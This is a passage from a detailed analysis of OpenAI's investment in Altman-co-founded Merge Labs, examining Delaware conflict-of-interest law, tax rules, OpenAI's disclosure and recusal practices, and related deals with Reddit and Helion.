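The Merge Labs deal is nearly the reverse of the Cerebras deal. OpenAI paid cash for its shares in Merge Labs, whereas Cerebras gave OpenAI shares in return for orders and a loan. Merge Labs has nothing to sell, and OpenAI has not announced any orders with it. Altman's personal tie to Merge Labs is much closer than his tie to Cerebras, because he helped found Merge Labs and sits on its board.

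"Circular" therefore poorly describes the trade between OpenAI and Merge Labs so far. It fits Altman's position better, since he is on both sides of the deal, but if he really owns no shares, it wrongly implies that the money comes back to him. It would better describe an OpenAI investment in Helion, where Altman's stake is worth $1.7 billion and would rise with the valuation.

### The case for the deal

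Companies often invest in products that make their own more useful. A maker of electric cars might fund charging stations, for example, because drivers are more likely to buy an electric car if they can charge it easily. The carmaker expects to recoup the money through car sales, and this is not usually considered improper. OpenAI has a similar reason to invest in BCIs. People mostly use ChatGPT on phones and computers made by other companies, which can favour their own AI products. A new kind of device could make OpenAI less dependent on those companies.

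This is a good reason to want BCIs to succeed, but a weaker one for buying shares in Merge Labs. If BCIs become common, OpenAI could offer its models on any device whose maker allowed it. Owning part of Merge Labs would help more if it came with a guarantee that the device would work with ChatGPT, or with an early look at the design. The only special right reported is the right to send an observer to board meetings, though OpenAI may have negotiated others in private.

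Defenders can also point out that Bain Capital and Gabe Newell invested in the same round. Investors who buy the same class of shares in a round normally pay the same price, and neither Bain nor Newell had an obvious reason to overpay as a favour to Altman. Their participation is evidence that the price was reasonable, but its strength depends on unpublished terms. It would be weaker if they invested small amounts or received extra rights in separate agreements. Startups also sometimes let early backers convert loans into shares at a discount, so investors in the same round may have paid different prices.

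Who set the price also matters. Bain probably led the round and may have negotiated the terms, but the $850 million target valuation, and the expectation that OpenAI would supply most of the money, had been in the press for five months and may have influenced it. Bain may have decided independently that the company was worth that much. But if it thought so only because OpenAI was going to pay for a large part of the research, its agreement is not a separate check on OpenAI's judgment.

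Investors who pay the same price per share can still contribute different amounts. Suppose OpenAI and Bain each paid $100 million for identical stakes, and OpenAI also provided $20 million in free research help. OpenAI would have given $120 million in cash and help for the same stake Bain got for $100 million. Bain would have no reason to object, because the free help would make its own shares more valuable. Paying the same price as outside investors is fair to OpenAI only if Merge Labs pays for the help or gives OpenAI something else of value in return.

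## What the law asks when a company funds its chief executive's other company

A company may lawfully invest in a business that its chief executive helped found. OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law sets the duties of its directors and officers and protects them from lawsuits if they handle such a conflict properly. Because a charity controls the company, federal tax rules and two state attorneys general also have a role, though a more limited one than it first appears.

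### Which deals section 144 covers

The main rule is section 144 of Delaware's corporation law. It used to provide only that a deal was not void merely because a director or officer had an interest in it. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), which the governor signed on 25 March, now bars courts from awarding damages or other remedies against a director or officer because of the conflict if the deal meets any one of three conditions. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbor.

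Section 144 applies when a director or officer of the corporation is also a director, officer or stockholder of the other organisation, or has a financial interest in it. Altman is a director of both companies, so the section covers the Merge Labs investment whether or not he owns shares in Merge Labs.

Separate rules apply to deals that benefit a controlling stockholder. A stockholder is controlling if they have a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus managerial power. Altman has almost no stake in OpenAI, so the ordinary rules for directors and officers apply to him.

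### Three ways to get protection

The usual way is a vote by the disinterested directors on the full board or a committee. They must know the important facts about the deal and the conflict, including any part the conflicted person played in starting or negotiating the deal. A majority of them must approve the deal "in good faith and without gross negligence". If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

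A deal can keep its protection under section 144 even if a conflicted director proposes it, argues for it and votes on it, provided that enough disinterested directors also approve. So if Altman "encouraged the investment", as Levingston and colleagues reported, that was not unlawful in itself, but the directors who approved the deal needed to know that he had done so.

A disinterested director is one who is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. "Material" means likely to impair the director's objectivity, and the relationship can be professional as well as financial. Altman would probably fail this test even without shares, because he is a director of Merge Labs, which had an interest in getting the money. If so, his vote would not count towards the majority.

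The test is also specific to each deal. An OpenAI director whose company buys a lot of software from OpenAI might not be impartial about OpenAI's prices but could still be impartial about investing in Merge Labs. The opposite would be true of a director who had invested in Merge Labs. For companies listed on a stock exchange, section 144 adds a strong presumption that directors who meet the exchange's independence rules are disinterested. OpenAI was a private company when it made the investment, so its directors would not get that presumption.

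The disinterested stockholders can also approve a deal by a majority of the votes they cast, if they are properly informed and not coerced. Nobody has reported such a vote on Merge Labs, and a company of OpenAI's size would be unlikely to hold one over an investment this small.

Without a valid vote of either kind, the conflicted person is still protected if they show that the deal was fair to the corporation and its stockholders. This is harder because a court then examines the deal itself.

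### How the courts have treated the amendment

The amendment was controversial, and stockholders challenged it almost immediately. On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the justices also allowed the change to apply to claims that arose before the amendment.

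The next obstacle for a critic of the Merge Labs deal would be getting into court. If OpenAI overpaid, the company suffered the loss, so its board normally decides whether to sue. A stockholder can sue on the company's behalf only by showing that the board could not make that decision fairly. In *Ayers v. Foley*, decided in June 2026, a stockholder cited directors' service on other boards with the chairman and the small stakes in sports teams they owned alongside him. The court found these ties insufficient, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*. Ordinary business ties between Altman and OpenAI's other directors would probably not be enough either.

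The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Dodiya v. Franklin* (2026) shows a limit of the protection. Whole Earth Brands, a food company, agreed to a takeover by a firm belonging to Martin Franklin, whose son Michael sat on Whole Earth's board. According to *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's account of the ruling, Michael allegedly sent his father's investment firm a confidential report that valued the company at $9.73 a share when the stock traded at $3.84. The board learned that he had leaked information, and he refused to promise to stay out of the sale. Even so, the board later gave him confidential material about it. The takeover went through at $4.875 a share.

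Most of the directors had no conflict, but the court held that their approval was not enough. If the allegations were true, the board could have been grossly negligent in running the sale, so the safe harbor did not justify dismissing the case at that early stage. The court still dismissed the claims against the five disinterested directors, because the company's charter protected them from paying damages for carelessness. The claims continued against Michael Franklin and another director who had his own conflict.

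The facts of that case were extreme, and nobody has alleged anything like them at OpenAI. But under the ruling, a court could look beyond the vote on Merge Labs to how the directors informed themselves and what they let Altman see. The ruling also suggests that if the directors had been careless, Altman would have more to fear from a lawsuit than they would.

The directors of an ordinary company must aim to increase its value for stockholders. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have more room to balance that aim against others. They could defend a BCI investment partly as a way to make AI more useful to humanity, even if they expected a modest return.

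Directors who make such a balancing decision get some protection under section 365(b) of the law if they are informed and disinterested and at least some sensible people would make the same decision. In July 2026, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, applied that protection to MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. Two of its lenders proposed a rescue that would raise their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. One lender's appointees to the board did not vote on the initial terms, and a committee of three disinterested directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser before approving the deal. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and never got a vote, but the court dismissed their case. A board that had used a similar committee for Merge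 Labs would be in a strong position.

### Dual fiduciaries and "entire fairness"

The leading case on divided loyalty is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. The Signal Companies owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two Signal executives who also sat on UOP's board used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, and concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal offered $21. UOP's other directors never saw the study, and the $3 difference was worth over $17 million to UOP's other stockholders.

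The court held that a person who is a director of two companies owes full loyalty to both, even when that is difficult. It suggested either having independent directors negotiate or having the person with both roles take no part.

Altman's problem with Merge Labs is similar even though OpenAI does not control the company. As a director of Merge Labs, he might know the lowest price its founders would accept, or that an experiment had gone badly. OpenAI would want to know both before it invested. As OpenAI's chief executive, he might know how much it was willing to pay, which would be just as useful to Merge Labs. Sharing what he knew with one company could harm the other, but keeping quiet could also be a failure of duty. Staying out of the negotiations would have avoided most of this conflict.

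*Weinberger* also set out the modern test of "entire fairness", which has two parts. Fair dealing covers the process: who started the deal and when, how the two sides negotiated, what the directors knew and how they approved it. Fair price covers the economics. The court considers both parts together, and the people defending the deal usually have to prove that it was fair.

Directors who follow a bad process do not always lose in court. In the 2013 *Trados* case, directors who also worked for venture capital funds approved a software company's sale, which paid the funds and left nothing for ordinary stockholders. The Court of Chancery criticised the directors' process but ruled in their favour because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

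One director's conflict does not automatically trigger this test. A court would be more likely to apply it to the Merge Labs investment if most of OpenAI's directors had conflicts, or if Altman had dominated the decision or hidden something important. The best evidence of a fair price would be what Bain Capital and Gabe Newell paid, though the court would also have to count OpenAI's research help as part of what OpenAI gave for its stake.

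### Whether the BCI company was OpenAI's opportunity

Delaware's corporate opportunity doctrine also bars an officer or director from taking for himself a business opportunity that rightly belongs to his company. No plaintiff, official or journalist appears to have accused Altman of doing this with Merge Labs, so the argument below only applies the rule to the reported facts.

The classic case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth was president of Loft, a chain of candy stores with soda fountains, when he got the chance to acquire the Pepsi-Cola formula and trademark. He took it for himself and a partner, and built up the business with Loft's money, staff and factory. The Delaware Supreme Court made him give his Pepsi shares to Loft.

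*Broz v. Cellular Information Systems*, from 1996, had the opposite result. Robert Broz was a director of Cellular Information Systems and sole owner of another mobile phone company, for which he bought a licence covering part of Michigan. Cellular Information Systems had recently been through bankruptcy, could not afford the licence and had been selling its own licences. Broz had also asked its chief executive and some of its directors, who told him the company was not interested. The court ruled for Broz, holding that he did not have to make a formal offer to the board first, although doing so would have given him a kind of safe harbor.

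Under these cases, no single factor is decisive. A court considers whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or expectation in it, and whether taking it put the officer in conflict with his duties.

OpenAI could afford to start a BCI company, since it became the largest investor in Merge Labs. It is less clear whether BCIs were in OpenAI's line of business, which under Delaware law includes activities that a company could naturally expand into. BCIs might qualify, because OpenAI called them an "important new frontier" in its January 2026 post and had bought a hardware startup, io, in 2025 to develop new devices for its software. But OpenAI had no reported experience with ultrasound or gene therapy, and calling BCIs a new frontier suggests that it was not yet in that business.

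The timing helps Altman because a court would look mainly at OpenAI's interests when the opportunity arose, and he was in touch with Sumner Norman more than a year before OpenAI's post. Blania's account also suggests that the idea came up among friends from Tools for Humanity, not through OpenAI. However, scientists may have taken Altman's call because he ran OpenAI, and the August 2025 reports suggest that, well before the deal closed, the founders expected OpenAI to supply most of the money.

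Until October 2025, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company, and Delaware lets such companies reduce or remove their managers' duties by contract. A claim about events in 2024 would therefore depend partly on what OpenAI's operating agreement allowed at the time.

Section 122(17) of the corporation law also lets a company renounce in advance its interest in particular opportunities, or in whole categories of them, through its charter or a board decision. Venture-backed startups often do this for directors who work at investment firms, because those directors regularly see competing companies, but the standard wording does not cover the startup's own employees. If OpenAI had waived its interest in BCI companies for Altman, this claim would almost certainly fail. The waiver would not settle whether OpenAI later invested in Merge Labs on fair terms.

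The court in *Guth* ordered Guth to hand over his Pepsi shares. If Altman has no shares in Merge Labs, OpenAI could not get that remedy, though it could try to recover other losses.

### What the controlling charity adds

Section 4958 of the US tax code penalizes insiders who receive an economic benefit from a charity worth more than what the charity gets in return. Insiders must repay the excess and pay a tax of 25 percent of it, plus another 200 percent if they don't repay it in time. Managers who knowingly approve the deal can owe a smaller tax. The law presumes a deal was reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approved it using data on comparable deals and recorded their reasons at the time.

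Altman is an insider of the OpenAI Foundation because he sits on its board, but the Foundation did not invest in Merge Labs. Section 4958 can also apply to benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls. Control generally means owning more than half of a corporation's stock, by votes or by value. The Foundation owns only about 26 percent of OpenAI's business by value, so whether it has control depends on how its special voting shares count. Only the Foundation can appoint the business's directors, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the restructuring, notes that the other stockholders can remove some of them by a two-thirds vote. It is therefore arguable whether section 4958 applies.

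Suppose it does, and that OpenAI overpaid by $50 million while Altman owned an equal founder's share of about 12 percent of Merge Labs. His benefit would be roughly $6 million and the first tax about $1.5 million. If he owned no shares, he would have no taxable benefit from the overpayment, because the tax applies only to economic benefits. If he and his family held more than 35 percent of the votes in Merge Labs, the company would count as an insider, and the whole $50 million could be an excess benefit.

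The Foundation's directors also have to protect its charitable assets, the largest of which is its stake in the business. They cannot ignore insiders draining money from the business, but they do not have to approve each of its investments. The two boards have nearly the same members, so if directors miss a problem while serving on one board, the other has few additional people who could catch it.

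Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". She could act if the Foundation's directors failed in their duties, for example by keeping directors of the for-profit company who undermined the mission. Her authority over charities does not include general supervision of the for-profit company, and the same is broadly true of California's attorney general.

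### The October 2025 agreements

Both attorneys general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* is dated 27 October 2025, eleven weeks before OpenAI announced the Merge Labs investment. In it, OpenAI agreed to have "robust corporate governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies". It also promised that a majority of the business's board would be independent and that three committees, including one for audit and risk, would have only independent directors. People who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties.

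The agreement does not specify what the conflict policies must contain. It does not bar investments in executives' companies, require a particular committee to review them or make OpenAI report them. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of a few major steps, such as a change of control, but not of a minority investment in a startup. The board itself decides which of its members are independent.

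The Delaware attorney general's public summary of her conditions does not mention conflict policies, but Not For Private Gain found a matching commitment in the full document. Not For Private Gain (2026) later rated OpenAI's compliance with that commitment as uncertain. As of September, the group had found no public confirmation that the three committees existed, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict policy. The group campaigned against the restructuring, but this finding is about missing documents, and OpenAI could easily fix the problem by publishing them.

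The agreements might matter in court because the protection in section 144 does not prevent claims that a deal violated a company's agreement with a government authority. If the company had no real conflict policy when it invested in Merge Labs, someone might argue that the deal broke OpenAI's promise to California. The case would be difficult because the promise is so general, and it is unclear who besides the attorney general could bring it.

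### If Altman holds shares in Merge Labs

If the reports are wrong, or if "no equity" leaves out options or promised shares, Altman would have a direct financial interest. Section 144 would still protect the deal if informed, disinterested directors had approved it properly. The greatest danger for him would be that the directors believed he owned nothing. An undisclosed stake would be an important fact, so their approval would no longer protect him, and he would probably have to show that the deal was fair. If he had a stake, there would also be shares to recover in a corporate opportunity claim, and the tax on excess benefits could apply.

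These facts would decide most of it:

- how many shares or options he has, when he got them and whether OpenAI's directors knew
- who at OpenAI approved the investment, and whether the board or a committee voted on it at all
- how the directors checked the price, and whether Merge Labs pays for OpenAI's research help
- whether OpenAI had a chance to build or own the BCI company itself, or had waived its interest

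### If he holds none

Altman's position is much safer if he has no shares, options or pay from Merge Labs. The tax on excess benefits would not apply to him unless a relative had a stake, and a corporate opportunity claim would be weak. Section 144 would still cover the deal because he sits on both boards, and he would need approval from directors who knew about his role.

What remains is the possibility that he put Merge Labs' interests ahead of OpenAI's. An executive can breach his duty of loyalty without making any money, and OpenAI could in principle recover what it lost. But a court would need good evidence that he had done so, because wanting a startup to succeed is compatible with honestly thinking it a good investment. It would help to know:

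- whether he negotiated for either company, or told one what the other would accept
- whether OpenAI's directors knew that he had encouraged the deal and that his business partners might profit from it
- whether any director who approved the deal had a stake in Merge Labs or close ties to its founders
- whether OpenAI considered other BCI companies

Stockholders may be able to find out some of this. Under the 2025 act, an OpenAI stockholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes, the papers directors received before a decision, and the questionnaires directors and officers fill in about their independence. The request has to be specific, and OpenAI can insist that the documents stay confidential, so the public might learn nothing new even if the request succeeds.

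## How OpenAI reviews its leaders' outside interests

A conflict-of-interest review has to start with disclosure, because directors can't judge a conflict they don't know about. Executives list their outside interests, and someone checks new deals against the lists. If a deal involves one of those interests, the executive steps aside and directors without a conflict decide. OpenAI has described its own procedure only in outline. Most of what is known comes from a tax return, courtroom testimony and press reports about older deals.

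### What the 2023 board did not know

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law review article on AI startups, lists the other directors as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman, who was also OpenAI's president, was not at the meeting.

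The directors were uneasy about how little they knew of Altman's startup investments, according to Business Today's summary of the *Journal* investigation. Some who voted to remove him felt that, without proper disclosures, they could not tell how he might gain from the deals he was making for OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee cited the same investigation but went further, saying the board had asked him to step down "due to" this problem. The investments were probably one reason among several, since Fan and Nguyen cite a source who blamed a clash between commercial ambitions and the nonprofit mission.

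OpenAI barred every board member at the time from holding a financial interest in OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported in the week of Altman's firing. The rule did not stop a director from owning a large part of another company that OpenAI was about to pay.

A full list of Altman's interests would also have been hard to keep. He had made hundreds of investments, and his firm Hydrazine launched a fourth fund in March 2023, eight months before he was fired. Documents obtained by Fortune (2023) showed that the University of Michigan's endowment had invested in that fund, in OpenAI and in OpenAI's venture fund. This was the first confirmation that Hydrazine managed money for institutions as well as for Altman, his brothers and his friends. A list of the shares in his own name would have been incomplete, because he also had obligations to the people whose money he invested.

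### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

The clearest example of a gap in disclosure is the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI launched in 2021 to invest in young AI companies with money from outside investors such as Microsoft. In February 2024, Axios reported that Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned the fund. OpenAI replied that this had been the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

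Toner later listed the fund among the things Altman had failed to tell the board. According to Quartz, she said on a podcast that he kept presenting himself as an independent director with no financial stake in OpenAI.

Toner and OpenAI could both be right. The owner of a venture fund's management company normally controls the fund's investments and gets a share of the profits, often 20 percent. If Altman had given up his share, he made no money from the fund, but he still legally controlled it, and the directors needed to know that to judge his independence. In March 2024, a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, who had helped run the fund since 2021. The transfer ended Altman's unusual ownership but did not settle whether he should have told the board about it earlier.

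A disclosure form limited to financial interests might not have covered the fund. Altman's seat on the Merge Labs board is also apparently unpaid, so whether he has to disclose it could depend on how broadly OpenAI's current form is worded.

### The rules the new board adopted

Altman returned as chief executive within five days, after nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to resign. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair of a new board, and D'Angelo was the only director to stay on. Lessin reports in *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?* that the agreement kept Altman off the board at first and called for an independent review of the old directors' allegations.

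The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust and concluded that his conduct had not required it. Altman then rejoined the board. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy, but it did not publish the new policy or WilmerHale's full report. Two years later, the *Journal* found that the details were still not public, according to Business Today.

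Taylor gave the fullest defence of the new system in mid-2024, when the *Journal* first examined Altman's investments at length. He said that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". According to Quartz, he also said that "our fully independent audit committee reviews all potential conflicts involving directors and officers".

Taylor's statement deserves some weight because he made it on the record and, as chair, could find out what Altman had disclosed, which outsiders cannot. But a chair who has chosen to keep a chief executive has a reason to defend him, and Taylor spoke more than a year and a half before OpenAI announced the Merge Labs deal. When the *Journal* returned to the subject in April 2026, the remark from Taylor that Business Today quoted explained why Altman was "uniquely qualified" to lead OpenAI and did not address his disclosures.

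Taylor also did not specify when the committee reviews deals or whether it can block one by itself. A committee that reviews a deal before negotiations start can ask for other candidates or appoint a different negotiator, but one that sees only the finished contract can do little except accept it, reject it or send it back.

### What the tax return adds

The most detailed official account of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy is in the nonprofit's public tax return for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, two months before the Merge Labs announcement. According to the return, directors and officers must disclose any potential conflict of interest. Each year they must also confirm that they are following the policy and fill in a disclosure form. The audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, oversees this process. OpenAI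 counted eight of its nine directors as independent at the end of 2024.

These rules are sensible, but they depend on people reporting their own interests. Altman was in touch with Sumner Norman by around September 2024, so he might have needed to list Merge Labs on his form for that year, before it had any investors. That depends on how OpenAI treats companies that are still being planned. The forms are private, and OpenAI wrote on the return that it made "no documents available to the public except as required by law".

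Outsiders also depend on Altman to know whether he owns shares in Merge Labs. His spokesman said he owns none, according to Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*. OpenAI's directors have not publicly confirmed this, though the spokesman should know and a false statement would be embarrassing.

OpenAI also answered no to all of the return's questions about deals with insiders. It reported no business transactions with its directors and officers, their relatives, or companies they control, and no loans or grants to them. These answers offer limited reassurance, because in 2024 OpenAI signed agreements with Reddit and Helion, two companies in which Altman had large stakes.

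The answers may still be correct, because they cover only the nonprofit's own deals, and OpenAI's commercial business is a separate legal entity. The questions about companies also apply only to those in which insiders own more than 35 percent. Altman testified that he owns roughly a third of Helion, just below that threshold.

The same gap will probably keep the Merge Labs investment out of the nonprofit's tax return. The 2026 return is not due until 2027, and if OpenAI's business bought the shares, the nonprofit could again truthfully answer no. The 2024 return mentions a requirement that contracts with the nonprofit be at least as favourable to it as a deal between unrelated parties would be, but it mentions no such requirement for the business's contracts with companies tied to executives.

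### Whether anyone reviewed the Merge Labs investment

The day after OpenAI announced the deal, Fintool's *OpenAI Bets $252M on Altman's Brain-Computer Startup, Challenging Musk's Neuralink* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that the investment "underwent independent board review". The article gives no link, document or named speaker to support the quotation. OpenAI's announcement does not mention a review, and no original statement containing the quoted words has been found.

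Fintool sells AI software for financial research, and the article's byline is "Fintool Agent", so a language model probably wrote it. The article also wrongly credits OpenAI with the whole $252 million. The quotation may be an AI invention or a garbled version of a statement about an older deal. When OpenAI announced its Reddit agreement in May 2024, it added a note disclosing that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the partnership and that its independent directors had approved it. Fintool's phrase resembles the end of that note. A spokesperson may also have told someone about a review of the Merge Labs deal, but without a source the claim should not count as evidence.

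OpenAI could easily have added a similar note to the Merge Labs post, which identified Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity" but didn't explain how the company handled the conflict.

A review may well have taken place, because the audit committee would have had to look at an investment in a company that the chief executive co-founded if it still worked as Taylor described in 2024. But an "independent board review" could mean that the committee questioned the price with help from an outside adviser, or only that it received a short memo after the terms were settled. Delaware's safe harbor requires informed approval by disinterested directors, which a review does not necessarily include.

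It is also not publicly known whether Altman recused himself from the Merge Labs decision or, if he did, when and who took his place. No public statement from him or OpenAI about recusal has surfaced.

The evidence about whose money it was is slightly better. OpenAI wrote that "OpenAI is participating" in the round, and SiliconANGLE named OpenAI Group PBC as the investor, though the outlet may just use full legal names, since it also wrote "Merge Labs Inc." in the same sentence. The August 2025 reports said the money was expected to come from OpenAI's ventures team, which could mean either the company or an affiliated fund. OpenAI has used both to invest in biosecurity startups. The company led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio, and its Startup Fund invested in Valthos, as TechInformed reported.

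Whether OpenAI or its Startup Fund paid for the investment affects who bears the risk and who has to approve the deal. If the fund paid, any loss would fall mainly on its outside investors, and its manager might have made the decision without OpenAI's board. If the company paid, the money belonged to OpenAI's shareholders, including the Foundation, and OpenAI's audit committee should have been involved. The company probably paid, since both OpenAI's wording and SiliconANGLE's suggest it did, but OpenAI has not confirmed which legal entity owns the shares.

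### What Altman means by recusal

In May 2026, Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what that meant in practice, Altman replied that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. That is narrower than having nothing to do with a decision, which is how many people understand "recused".

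An executive can shape a deal before either of those steps. Suppose a hospital's head of purchasing owns part of a company that makes surgical gloves. She suggests the company to the hospital, tells her colleagues its gloves are excellent, gives them the sales figures and negotiates a price. Then she leaves the room while a committee votes. The committee can turn the deal down, but it is considering only one supplier and most of what it knows came from her, so it cannot tell whether another company would have offered better gloves for less.

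Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal, although he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the 2024 agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). His definition of recusal would allow all of this, and his statements are consistent if recusal begins only when the formal decision does.

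There is a reasonable case for a narrow recusal. A chief executive who has followed a company for years may know things about it that nobody else at OpenAI does. The directors would be foolish to ignore him, and Delaware law does not require them to. But they have to treat what he tells them as a seller's case and have it checked by someone less eager for the deal.

It is hard to find someone inside OpenAI who can review Altman's startup independently, because nearly everyone there reports to him, directly or indirectly. An analyst assessing the startup knows that Altman will hear about a negative report, even if he has promised to stay out of the final decision. Under a broader recusal, an independent director would choose the review team and receive its findings, and Altman would answer questions in writing so that the directors could see exactly what he had contributed.

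### The Reddit deal

The best-documented test of OpenAI's approach is its May 2024 agreement to use Reddit's content. GeekWire put the agreement's value at $200 million. Altman's Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public two months earlier, according to Reuters. Reddit's share price rose 13 percent on news of the agreement, Quartz reported. If his stake was still worth about $600 million before the rise, it gained about $78 million in value. He had sold his shares by the end of 2025, but reports of the trial don't include the sale price.

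Molo told the court that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman responded that the deal came out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said other people were in the room and the board was to approve any final terms. "This was a well-discussed standard corporate recusal," he testified.

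The arrangement had safeguards. By his account, the directors knew about his shares when they invited him, and they kept the final decision for themselves. Having colleagues present made it harder for him to trade away OpenAI's interests unnoticed, and OpenAI disclosed his shareholding when it announced the deal. A company facing a legal claim also has good reason to send someone who understands the dispute.

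But Altman helped negotiate the contract, so most people would not call this recusal. It is more accurately described as a disclosed conflict with board approval, which may have been lawful. His testimony also differs from OpenAI's 2024 note, which credited the chief operating officer with leading the partnership and did not mention Altman's part in the talks. Both could be true if the chief operating officer led and Altman helped, but a reader of the note would probably have assumed that Altman had stayed out of the talks.

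The board's approval could protect OpenAI from a clearly bad contract but was less useful against a mediocre one. Nobody has shown that OpenAI overpaid, but if a tougher negotiator could have gotten the same content for $170 million, directors who saw only the $200 million version would have had no easy way of knowing. The board could have reduced this risk by having Altman brief the negotiators and then leave the talks to them.

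The table compares his definition of recusal with what is known about his part in the Reddit and Merge Labs deals.

| Stage | Covered by Altman's definition? | Reddit, 2024 | Merge Labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing the deal | No | Arose from mediation, he testified | He "encouraged" it, according to unnamed sources |
| Vouching for the other company | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Supplying information | No | The board wanted his context, he testified | Unknown |
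| Negotiating | No | He took part | Unknown |
| Deciding to proceed | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Approving the final terms | Yes | Left to the board, he testified | Unknown |
| Managing the relationship afterwards | Not mentioned | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row may matter most for Merge Labs. OpenAI promised to work with the startup on AI models, so it has to keep deciding how many researchers and how much computing capacity the project gets. Those decisions rarely go to a board committee. In April 2026, the company said Altman was concentrating on research, fundraising and securing computing capacity, according to Business Today. Merge Labs needs both research help and computing capacity from OpenAI. Unless his recusal continues after the investment, Altman could help Merge Labs through ordinary management decisions that no director would review.

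### Whether his colleagues can be disinterested

Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the obvious person to take over if Altman steps aside, but he has financial ties to Altman. He holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee's letter, which cites disclosures at the trial.

Brockman has little financial reason to favour Altman over OpenAI. His OpenAI stake is worth nearly $30 billion. The size of his share in the family fund is not public, but even if it were worth $30 million, that would be about 0.1% of his OpenAI stake. The fund would gain from the Merge Labs deal only if it owned shares in Merge Labs, and there are no reports that it does.

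Brockman's loyalty to Altman is a better reason for doubt. He resigned the same day the board fired Altman in 2023. Someone who gave up his job over Altman's removal, even briefly, is a poor choice to decide whether OpenAI should invest in Altman's other company. Brockman might well fail Delaware's test for a disinterested director in a deal with an Altman company. The test may never have applied to him, because he was not on the nonprofit's board at the end of 2024. He could still influence a deal by choosing the staff who assess it or by recommending it to the directors. Nobody has reported whether he worked on the Merge Labs investment.

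Altman's disclosure form should list his interest in the family fund, and Brockman's form should list his share. The audit committee would need to read both forms together to notice that the person standing in for Altman was also his co-investor. On the tax return, OpenAI answered no to a question about business relationships among directors, officers and key employees. But the return lists Brockman only as a former director and president of the nonprofit, so the answer probably did not cover him.

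The independent directors are better placed to judge Altman's deals. They don't work for him, and most received between about $99,000 and $144,000 from OpenAI's business in 2024, an amount unlikely to matter much to people with careers like theirs. OpenAI has also turned down at least one investment Altman wanted, in Helion, so his support does not guarantee approval.

Even so, directors may hesitate to challenge Altman after 2023, when nearly the whole staff threatened to leave over his firing and most of the directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats. Refusing to invest in a startup is a far smaller step and would be unlikely to set off another revolt, but a director who doubted the Merge Labs deal might have decided it was too small to be worth a fight with Altman.

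## Helion and Stoke Space: requests to fund companies Altman already owned

OpenAI declined to invest in Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, that is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman owns about a third of Helion, so anyone can use its share price to work out how much he benefits. Any benefit to him from Merge Labs is hard to measure because he apparently has a board seat there and no shares.

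### From early investor to chair

Four founders, including the chief executive, David Kirtley, started Helion in 2013. Altman, a friend of the founders, testified that he first invested in 2015, according to Reuters, but Business Today reported that he had held shares since 2014. The discrepancy may be related to Y Combinator, which usually takes a small stake in the startups it accepts. GeekWire reported that Altman recruited Helion into Y Combinator's programme and became chair of Helion's board shortly afterwards, in 2015.

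In 2021, Altman put $375 million into Helion's $500 million funding round. It was his largest personal investment, according to Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026). That is a quarter of the $1.5 billion Helion had raised in total by June 2026.

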